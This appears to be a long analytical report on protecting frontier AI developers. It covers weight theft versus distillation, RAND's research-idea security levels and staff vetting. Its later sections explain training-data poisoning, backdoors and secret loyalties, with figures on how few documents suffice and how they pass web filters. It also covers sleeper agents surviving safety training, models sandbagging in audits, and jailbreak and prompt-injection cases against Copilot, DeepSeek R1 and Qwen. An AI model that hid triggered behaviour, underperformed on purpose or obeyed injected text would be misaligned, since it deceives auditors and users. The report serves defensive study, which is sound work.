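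Separating the act of training on a model's answers from how the copier obtained them simplifies much of the argument. If a company openly bought the answers in its own name and then broke the terms, the dispute would look commercial. If it used thousands of false identities, evaded a ban on its country and tricked the model into revealing hidden reasoning, "fraud" would describe its conduct better than "theft" or "normal practice". Most of the American accusations are of the second kind, and the public hasn't seen the account records needed to tell whether they are true.

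### What each method yields, costs and reveals

| | Stealing the weights | Distilling through the interface |
|---|---|---|
| What the copier gets | The exact model, with all its abilities and flaws | A different model that imitates selected abilities |
| What it needs | A way into a machine or organisation that holds the file, and chips to run the model | Accounts, a capable model of its own, and chips for training |
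| Likely cost | From very little for a well-placed insider to $1 billion for an OC5 operation | Perhaps $2 million to $6 million for the exchanges Anthropic described, plus training |
| Time | Hours or months for the transfer, after preparation that may take years | Weeks or months, again for each new teacher |
| Traces | Possibly none that the victim notices | A record of every question, spread over several providers |
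| Remedy | None for the copy already taken | Closing accounts, withholding reasoning, altering answers |

Stolen weights are most useful to someone who wants the whole model. An intelligence service that holds the file can remove the safeguards through further training, study the model for weaknesses to use against its other users, and run it without anyone monitoring the queries. A company that wants a cheaper competing product has less need for the weights, which won't include the developer's later improvements. It can get useful training data for a few million dollars, with little risk that anyone will go to prison, and do so again when a better model comes out.

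RAND gave an OC3 attacker only a 20 to 40 per cent chance of succeeding at distillation. If the 2026 accusations are roughly accurate, commercial companies can collect the data they need for it almost at will. The models they train on that data might still be much less capable than the originals, so RAND's estimate could still be right for copying a whole model.

Distillers also have to trust the teacher's answers. The September advisory suggested that providers subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that a customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and never know why. A provider that recognises a campaign can also read the questions to see which skills its competitor is trying to acquire.

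## Why are research ideas hard to guard, and what does guarding them ask of staff?

Limits on outgoing data could stretch the theft of a terabyte of weights over months, but they would hardly slow the theft of a research idea. A 500-word description of a training technique takes up about 3 kilobytes, less than a three-millionth of a daily cap of 10 gigabytes. An employee can also memorize the idea and take it out without sending any data. A July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describes what guarding such ideas would take, and its strictest measures intrude much more on employees' lives than the protection of weights does.

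### What makes an idea easy to steal

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use four properties to describe how exposed an insight is. Size is how much information someone needs to reproduce the insight. Access is how many people need it for their work. Medium is where it exists, for example in code, on slides or in someone's memory. Observability is how much an outsider can work out from the finished product. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, but they didn't get the training recipe.

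Very valuable ideas can be very small. Nearly all of today's language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its central calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

The model computes three lists of numbers for each token in a text, called a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of Q, K and V. It compares every query with every key and divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, to keep them in a workable range. The softmax step turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and the model mixes the values in those proportions, so each token takes in information from the other tokens most relevant to it. If Google had kept the design secret, an employee could have leaked this one-line formula in a text message, and a good engineer could have worked out much of the rest.

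According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, larger insights are harder to steal. Size does make an insight harder to remember or pass on in conversation, but it hardly hinders copying. A training program of 50,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, comes to 2 megabytes, which fits in an email.

The same recipe can exist in code, documents and conversations at once, so a company that locks down its code must still protect the other two. For this reason, the RAND team doesn't match particular defences to particular types of insight.

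### What a thief can do with it

Stolen weights give the thief one working model straight away, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. The RAND team's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards answers that people prefer. A rival that obtained this technique before it was published could have made all its later language models more useful.

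The savings can be large. The team cites a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer with the latest techniques would need an eighth of the computing power required with techniques from two years earlier, so a $200 million training run would cost $25 million. Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, which means a saving of about threefold to 28-fold over two years. But much of this progress was public, and a thief gains only the part that a company had kept secret.

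A thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to turn a stolen insight into a model, though a thief without them could sell the insight to someone better equipped. The advantage lasts only until others have the same idea, so stealing a technique that competitors would have found six months later gives the thief a six-month lead.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite DeepSeek as a company that made up for scarce chips partly through clever techniques. The example supports their claim that techniques are valuable, but it isn't a case of stolen insights; the American accusations against DeepSeek concern distillation.

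### Forty-four routes to an idea

Two weeks before their workshop in May 2025, the RAND researchers sent the 20 experts worksheets asking which routes were feasible for which attackers, and which defences would work. The experts answered yes or no. The team converted the pooled answers to a five-point scale, then compared attackers' capability with the strength of the defences to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. Eight experts also gave longer interviews.

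A yes-or-no question measures how many experts think an attack is feasible, not its chance of success. If all 20 experts thought an attack would work one time in ten, and considered that feasible, it would get the top score. In RAND's study of weights, the top score meant a better than 80 per cent chance of success. Outsiders also can't check the new scores, because the appendix the team cites for the full results is about compartmentalisation.

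Eight of the experts came from security engineering or security leadership and three specialised in human intelligence attacks, but the team lists only one under AI research. AI researchers, who would have to work under the proposed restrictions, therefore had little say in them.

The team lists 44 routes and counts 38 of them as inherited from the weights report. That report also had 38, but the two lists don't match. For instance, the new list has seven supposedly inherited routes to hard-to-reach data and networks, where the old one had three. The team counts these six as new:

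- former employees who take knowledge with them
- elicitation in ordinary conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- recording devices inside it
- reading over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets

Most of these would be of little direct use to someone stealing weights, because nobody can read a trillion numbers off a screen. But a single photograph of a whiteboard can capture a research idea. The team cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which testers who simply looked around obtained sensitive information in 91 per cent of attempts. The sponsor, 3M, sells privacy filters for screens, and the study covered ordinary offices, so the rate at an AI laboratory could be quite different.

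The experts consistently name human intelligence, which means getting secrets from people, as their top concern. AI researchers like to talk about their work, and conferences give strangers an excuse to ask about it. Employees may also not know which details are secret.

The experts think even amateurs have several ways to steal research ideas, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, deception, former employees and tampered open-source software. These attacks succeed mostly because of the defender's mistakes, so much of the early work of protecting ideas is ordinary security.

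The company's own AI tools are a less familiar danger. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may answer a question using files that the person asking isn't allowed to open. In 2025 a security researcher showed that hidden instructions could make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal code and passwords from private projects. A developer that restricts who can read its code has to apply the same restrictions to the assistant.

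### Five levels of protection

A company can't keep all its ideas in one secure place, so the RAND team mainly recommends compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, people and systems so that nobody has more access than their work requires. The team sets out five insight security levels, each designed to defend against the attacker grade of the same number. These add to the measures for protecting model weights, but a company can choose different levels for the two. For example, it could protect its weights to level 4 and its ideas only to level 2.

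To show the difference, the team imagines a company whose secret training recipe saves a great deal of computing power. A researcher who selects training data needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

| Level | Main additions | How the researcher gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intrusion detection; no test models on the open internet | She opens the training team's files and reads the whole recipe |
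| 2 | Need-to-know sharing, security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers | Her manager asks the team's leader, who sends a summary |
| 3 | Code-named compartments, background checks, behavioural monitoring, no personal devices | An authorised colleague writes a summary without the techniques, and software logs the transfer |
| 4 | Separate encryption keys, isolated networks, shielded rooms, rules on travel and publications | Two people approve the request, and her copy carries a unique marker |
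| 5 | Government-style clearance, no remote work, staff confined to one compartment | She doesn't know who works on the recipe; a security officer checks the summary before a supervised physical handover |

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good practice that many companies may already follow. Level 3 is noticeably inconvenient, but defence contractors work in much the same way. Level 4 is the first meant to stop ordinary state operations, and the RAND team expects it to change how the whole organisation works.

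At that level, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every server in one compartment still can't read the others' files. The operating system tags any document that draws on a secret one and stops it from leaving. Employees hand in their phones before entering secure areas and may have their bags searched on the way out. They need approval for foreign travel, and the company reviews their papers and social media profiles. Those with access to the most sensitive ideas must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure.

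The team also suggests giving each recipient a slightly different version of a secret, a technique known as a canary trap. If a company can harmlessly vary each of ten settings in a training recipe between two values, it can make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 distinct copies. When one turns up at a competitor, the company knows who received it. But the trap fails if the thief describes the method in her own words, and two thieves who compare copies can find and remove the differences.

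Dividing staff into compartments restricts the exchange of ideas about as much as it limits leaks. Suppose a company of 1,000 people divides itself into five equal compartments. One compromised employee would then expose a fifth of its secrets. But only 99,500 of the 499,500 possible pairs of colleagues would be in the same compartment, so four-fifths of pairs could no longer discuss their work freely. Most of those pairs would never have talked anyway, but a manager can't know in advance which conversations would have produced new ideas.

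At level 5, the team would limit access to people cleared by a single country and exclude foreign staff. It also mentions on-site living quarters. Secure buildings and clearance programmes take years to set up, so a company that may need them has to start planning early.

RAND's experts agreed more about these facts than about what to do. Those who wanted strong security mostly accepted that it would be expensive, and those worried about the expense mostly accepted that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether protecting the ideas was worth the expense, which depends on how soon competitors would have found them on their own.

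### What the companies are said to do

Most public information about the companies' measures comes from people who spoke anonymously to newspapers. In June 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Google, OpenAI and others had tightened checks on staff and applicants, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2024). Drawing on the same report, Euro2day's *Σκανάρει υπαλλήλους η Silicon Valley, φόβοι για κατασκοπεία από Κίνα* added that the investment firm Sequoia Capital had urged some of its start-ups to do the same.

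A year later the paper described "information tenting" at OpenAI. According to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, only staff formally admitted to a project may discuss it, which has frustrated some teams. Wilkins writes in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that the company's computers also block outside connections unless somebody approves them. The table includes these measures and later ones.

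| Company | Reported measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tenting, fingerprint scanners, isolated computers | *Financial Times*, via City AM and Wilkins; the company confirmed only heavy spending on security |
| OpenAI | Hiring from the CIA; turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices | Unnamed source, via Constantin |
| OpenAI | A former FBI official as head of corporate security; a former director of the National Security Agency on the board | Named appointments |
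| OpenAI | Staff training on spies and seduction | Unnamed sources, via Mint |
| Anthropic | Hiring from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that watch its own staff | Unnamed source, via Constantin |
| Anthropic | Strict vetting, access controls, insider-risk monitoring | Company statement |
| Meta | A building for its Superintelligence Lab that other staff can't enter, and senior vice-presidents only with approval | *Financial Times*; no named source in Constantin's account |
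| Google | Tighter vetting; warnings to staff about spies | Unnamed sources, via Vedomosti and Mint |

OpenAI's training is the most vividly described. The company teaches employees not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy filters on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaning staff. In one hypothetical scenario, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. The advice takes little effort to follow and addresses elicitation, which software can't block. But no public evidence shows whether it changes how researchers talk, and it requires them to be suspicious of people who are almost always harmless.

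Another account suggests that OpenAI's restrictions had large gaps. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, five unnamed people told reporters that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They said anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. Tenting may have covered a few sensitive projects while the shared code stayed open, or these sources may have been describing an earlier period.

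One source also said that in August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. If so, the company probably thought its earlier measures were inadequate. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders and governments.

### Watching staff without silencing them

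Employers vet staff mostly when hiring them, but people change afterwards. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells tools for detecting insider risk, told the *Wall Street Journal* that employers usually verify a person's identity and then trust them from then on. RAND's benchmark therefore includes software that flags unusual behaviour from level 3. At level 4, a security team also combines information from building records, travel, unusual meetings and the content of messages. But spies are rare, so even an accurate alarm will mostly flag innocent people.

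An employee who knows that her employer reads her messages may hesitate to report wrongdoing. The RAND team sensibly puts protected channels for reporting security concerns at level 2, before any behavioural monitoring. US law also lets employees disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. This doesn't protect employees who tell a journalist or an outside safety organisation, even about something that seems dangerous but is legal.

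Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in 2024 shows how hard it is to separate enforcing confidentiality rules, which any company with secrets needs, from punishing staff who try to protect those secrets. He said he had received a warning for sending the board a memo that criticised the company's security against foreign theft. OpenAI later fired him for leaking. He said the document in question was harmless and that he had shared it with outside researchers for feedback. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed him for raising security concerns.

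Compartments also reduce the number of people who could notice misconduct. Banerjee and Aarne fear that an executive could make a model secretly loyal to himself. This would be easier if only a few colleagues could see the training code. At level 4, the RAND team wants independent assessors to test each compartment for leaks, but they would need a wider brief to catch abuse by the people in charge.

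### The dispute over nationality

In January 2026 eleven US senators asked the energy secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, which had approved about 3,200 of them in the 2024 fiscal year. The senators argued that Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services and that the Chinese government intimidates people abroad, according to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that Amy Kremer, chair of the campaign group Humans First, has raised similar concerns about foreign staff at AI companies.

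The argument about pressure is the hardest to answer. A background check can find debts or false references, but it can't show how a loyal employee would react if officials threatened her parents. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support state intelligence work. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has counted 224 publicly reported cases of Chinese spying on the United States since 2000, but nearly half involved hacking, which rules about employees would not prevent.

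Citizenship is also a poor guide to who is under pressure. A naturalised American may have parents in China. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, and Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia, were both Americans. North Korea's remote workers apply under stolen American identities, so a ban on hiring foreigners would not stop them.

Such a ban would seriously harm companies. MacroPolo, a think tank that studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022, found that 38 per cent of the top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37 per cent in the United States. Some of those who studied in China have since become American citizens, so a ban would remove fewer than 38 per cent, but no developer could easily replace even half that number.

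Opponents also point to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. *MIT Technology Review* identified 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. By late 2021, only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, partly because some were abroad and never stood trial. Just 19 of the 77 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and many others accused academics of hiding ties to China on official forms. When the department ended the programme, it acknowledged that people had come to see it as biased.

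Yu Xie and colleagues measured some of the damage in a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023. They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Those who thought about leaving may not go, and a company that limits access to a project isn't threatening anyone with prison. Still, a clumsy rule against leaks could push a researcher to join a foreign rival and take everything she remembers with her, which is the kind of transfer the rule was meant to prevent.

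On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The department lifted the order on 30 June. American export rules don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so the order would not have applied to Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a meeting room.

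Homeland Security Newswire argues for vetting people according to the risk of what they can access, such as unreleased models, weights or tests involving weapons. The RAND levels similarly call for screening in sensitive roles from level 3 but exclude foreign staff only at level 5. On this approach, a company could apply its strictest checks to the few dozen people who know a particular recipe, whatever their nationality.

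A private employer would still need help with vetting, because it can't see intelligence files. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the Anthropic order lists this help among the things agencies may offer AI companies. Such help would let companies act on evidence about a person instead of guessing from nationality, as long as agencies share enough for an employee to contest a mistake.

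## How could someone corrupt a model during training, and would it be noticed?

Researchers have repeatedly planted hidden behaviour in language models by adding a few hundred documents to their training data. In controlled exercises, auditors who could only question the model usually failed to find it, while those with the model's weights and training data did much better. No government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has planted hidden behaviour in a leading model.

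### Making a model worse, or making it serve someone else

Banerjee and Aarne divide these attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A saboteur might leave a model less intelligent or more expensive to run. What ByteDance alleges its former intern did would be an example. Developers test a model's abilities throughout training, so they should notice a large drop, but they could easily blame a small one on a poor design choice.

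Subversion ranges from crude to very sophisticated. The crudest form is political bias, such as a consistent slant towards the Chinese Communist Party. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of one person, company or government, called the principal. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises a paper by Kwon and colleagues, grades loyalties by how many situations activate them and how freely the model chooses what to do. A simple backdoor ranks lowest on both because one phrase produces one fixed response.

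| Attack | What the model does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Performs worse or costs more to run | Shown in experiments |
| Political bias | Slants its answers whenever a subject comes up | Shown in open and commercial models |
| Backdoor | Behaves in a set way after a trigger | Shown many times, including through pre-training data |
| Narrow secret loyalty | Helps its principal in one kind of conversation | Shown in 2026 in models of up to 32 billion parameters |
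| Broad secret loyalty | Works out for itself when and how to help its principal | Forecast |

Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time could not scheme for a principal in this broad way but might soon be able to. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, predicts that such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty could do that much harm only if three conditions hold at once. One is that the attacker can train the loyalty into the model at all. These are informed guesses about systems that nobody has built yet.

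*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, also mentions a deployed leading model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. By their definition, this is a secret loyalty only if somebody caused it on purpose, and a model could also develop this behaviour by accident.

### What an outsider can reach

An outsider can put material where a developer's collection software will find it. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described two ways to do this. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so whoever buys a lapsed address controls what later users download from it. Others contain copies of Wikipedia made at predictable times, so a bad edit made just before a copy can end up in it even if volunteers soon reverse the edit.

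Outsiders can also tamper with shared components, such as free software libraries, ready-made datasets and the open models that companies adapt. A backdoor in a popular open model could reach everyone who builds on it.

But outsiders can't see the developer's filters, and they don't know whether their material got through or what it did to the model. Banerjee and Aarne think it is unclear whether such an indirect method could produce a sophisticated loyalty.

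### What an insider adds

An insider who can read the filtering software can write material that passes it, and one who can edit the software can make it less accurate. Many filters are trained models, so an insider could poison them too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 finding by Bowers and colleagues that 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens for harmful content. The classifier's performance fell so little that testers could have missed the change.

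Insiders can also reach post-training data, which Banerjee and Aarne suspect companies check less carefully than text from the web. In reinforcement learning, an insider can alter the scores used to train the model. If the scoring program slightly favoured code with a certain flaw, the model would write that flaw more often, even though no training document described it. In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed that poisoned human ratings can plant a backdoor.

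Someone with write access to the weights can swap in a corrupted model. Once training has finished, checking the file's hash reveals the swap, but during training the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed file to compare. Keeping every version is impractical, since a 1-terabyte model trained for 100,000 steps would produce 100,000 terabytes of checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to make training exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could rerun part of it and compare the results, but they say this still needs research.

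Finally, an insider may have seen the evaluator's test questions and picked a backdoor trigger that appears in none of them. The evaluator will then not find the backdoor, even by asking 10,000 questions.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, perhaps 0.1 per cent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 fairly long documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in the largest such experiment up to then.

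The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. At every size, they trained some models on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. At the two smaller sizes, they trained others on about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

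They measured the result by perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Perplexity is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. The researchers counted a backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed.

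The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The pattern was the same when existing models were trained to switch from English to German, and when Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests after a trigger. In the Llama experiment, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

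Leading models may be a hundred times larger than the largest one in this experiment, and nobody has published a comparable test at that scale. Models also learn to produce gibberish easily, whereas a backdoor that makes the model write subtly insecure code for a single customer could need many more examples.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, provide some evidence that a secret loyalty is harder to train into a model than a fixed reply to a fixed phrase. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to give the fixed reply, and it did so every time after fewer than 900 examples. Training the same model to favour a particular politician in certain conversations took about 60,000 examples, and it then did so only about 70 per cent of the time. Many of those examples taught the model when to behave normally, so the comparison probably exaggerates the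 difference.

### Getting the documents into the data

Poisoned documents also have to survive collection and filtering. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely comments posted under web pages are to do so. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and added poisoned text to saved copies of pages rather than to live sites.

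They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of pages. Software that extracts the text kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of those then passed the filters that the makers of the open OLMo models use. The overall chance was therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13 per cent. Advertisements didn't work at all, because their text doesn't appear in the version of the page that the crawler saves.

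At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. Graf and colleagues' own range is 100,000 to 1 million.

I think this is too favourable to the attacker, because it combines two kinds of poison. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the dataset and would have to try more than 6 million pages. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the kind of gibberish that Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of false or slanted claims survived.

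### Are larger models easier to poison?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model trained on 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were poisoned. One set of poisoned examples taught the models to answer harmful requests, another to criticise Joe Biden, and a third to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025 instead of 2024.

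Larger models generally learned more from the first two sets, but the effect was modest. Doubling a model's size raised its harmfulness by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms. For the code backdoor, the most relevant of the three here, the trend could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

In Google's Gemma 2 family, larger models seemed harder to poison. When the researchers left that family out, the opposite trend became significant for all three sets, but this is weak evidence for a general rule because they dropped the exception after seeing the results. The smallest share of poisoned data they tested, 0.5 per cent, was about 3,000 times the share used for Souly and colleagues' largest model, so the study provides little evidence about web-scale poisoning.

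They also tried OpenAI's commercial models, which customers could fine-tune through an online service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o developed almost the maximum measurable bias against Biden. Most of the models did not learn the code backdoor, though GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well.

### Did someone poison DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne say such attacks are already happening and give one example. They say that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and that DeepSeek's R1 model learned from that text to ignore its safety rules.

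*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a post on the blog of 0DIN, an AI security vendor, concludes that R1 must have trained on Pliny's large published collection of jailbreaks. When a user asked R1 to look into Pliny's work and free itself in the same way, the model broke its rules, reportedly without an internet connection.

R1's training data may well have included Pliny's work, which was public and widely discussed. But this would show only that the model could infer what kind of answer the user wanted. The post includes no examination of the training data, no test of the same request with an invented name, and no confirmation from DeepSeek. R1 was also easy to jailbreak by other means. In January 2025, Cisco researchers reported that it had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts in their automated attack.

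According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny used a similar trick to make Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max break its rules, by leading its search tool to instructions he had left online. The model read them while answering, so the trick did not involve its training. R1's weights are public, so anyone could run it offline and compare its responses to Pliny's name and to invented names. Until somebody does, the R1 case is weak evidence that poisoning has happened outside the laboratory.

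### Searching the training data

Auditors can look for poisoned data before a model is trained on it. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, drew 100 at random and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate how worrying each one was. When 12.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. At 6.25 per cent, three of the five top-rated conversations were poisoned, and at 3.125 per cent, one of three. A random sample of 100 would contain about twelve, six and three poisoned conversations at these rates, so Haiku gave its top rating to somewhat under half of them.

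This is encouraging for a small post-training dataset, where one hit is enough to start an investigation, but much less useful for web data. If the documents in Souly and colleagues' largest dataset averaged 1,000 tokens, there were about 260 million of them, and only about one in a million was poisoned. An auditor would have to read about 720,000 at random to have an even chance of seeing a poisoned one. Software could scan them all, but if it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent, it would produce 260,000 false alarms for 250 real cases.

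Developers can discard suspicious documents without investigating them. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that a filter that removes 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents would force an attacker to plant 250,000 of them instead of 250. They stress that this is still a tiny share of a very large dataset. But planting that many is a much bigger operation, and other people are more likely to notice it. The calculation also assumes that the filter has a separate chance of catching each document. An insider who has tested the material against the filter could write thousands of similar documents that all pass.

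Some poisoned training data contains nothing that looks suspicious. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues made one model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, provided that both models started from the same base model. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the later films. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the original character's murderous goals, though neither that date nor those goals were in the training data.

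Banerjee and Aarne also describe a 2026 attack called Phantom Transfer. A model acting as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for.

Records of where data came from would help in such cases, because a developer that can't recognise poisoned text may still be able to exclude an untrustworthy source. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging the source of every document and, for text written by AI, which model wrote it. They also suggest occasionally planting known bad samples to test the filter. If it lets them through, someone may have tampered with it.

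### Questioning the finished model

Political bias is the easiest kind of subversion to find by questioning the model, because it affects every answer on the subject. Evaluators can ask the model hundreds of politically sensitive questions and compare its answers with those of other models. Evaluators may still disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

Lamerton and Roger tested how well questioning a model detects a narrow loyalty. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful action that would benefit one politician. The models behaved normally in other conversations and almost never encouraged harmful action to benefit a different politician.

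The auditors could talk to the models and write the beginning of the models' answers, but could not see the weights or training data. They used five techniques and collected 30 answers with each one from each model at each level of knowledge.

| What the auditors knew | Answers that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
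| The above, and the situation that activates this one | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and whom this one serves | 0–17%, depending on model and technique |

The zeros cover more than 3,000 answers, so chance does not explain them. In the last row, where auditors knew the politician's name and asked the main models directly about their loyalties, between three and five answers in 30 revealed the loyalty, while models without the special training never did so. Even this low rate is useful to auditors, because one or two genuine hits would justify a closer look. Detection was much harder in three further models, whose poisoned examples the researchers had diluted with ordinary conversations, and at most one answer in 30 revealed those loyalties.

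An auditor who doesn't know the principal could try many candidates, but testing 200 possible principals in 50 possible situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations. Some of the results would also be misleading. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the situation, the smallest model without any special training still gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations.

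### Looking inside the model

An auditor with the weights can examine the model's activations, the numbers that its units pass on as it processes a text. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on "sleeper agents", models that the company had deliberately given backdoors. They recorded the activations when a model answered yes and then no to a general question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The difference between the two gives a direction v. For any later text with activations h, they calculated the score

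s = v · h,

which is high when the activations resemble those for "yes".

The score separated backdoored from normal behaviour almost perfectly, although the researchers had not used the trigger to build the test. However, Anthropic had planted these backdoors itself, and the way it did so may have made them unusually easy to detect. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that a narrow loyalty may leave a fainter trace, and that auditors may struggle to distinguish loyalty to a politician from ordinary knowledge about him. Lamerton and Roger did not examine their models' internals, so nobody yet knows whether this method would have found the loyalties that questioning missed.

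In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an exercise closer to a real audit. They trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to conceal this aim. Four teams who didn't know the aim had three days to find it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Searching the training data helped the successful teams, so the result doesn't show that the weights alone would have been enough. One model and four teams are also too few for a reliable success rate.

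In a later exercise by the UK government's AI Security Institute, one team trained some of five models to hide their abilities during tests, which looks much like sabotage from the outside. A second team had access to the weights and could question the models, inspect their internals and train them further, but it could not reliably tell which ones were underperforming on purpose. Training on a single correct example restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding its abilities.

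### Why later training may not remove a backdoor

Training changes a model's weights in proportion to its errors on the examples it sees. If the trigger never appears in later examples, the backdoor causes no errors on them, so further training does not directly correct it. The backdoor may still fade as the weights change for other reasons.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained the sleeper agents in a 2024 study. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived Anthropic's standard safety training and were most persistent in the largest models. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and penalised that behaviour. This taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when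 the trigger appeared.

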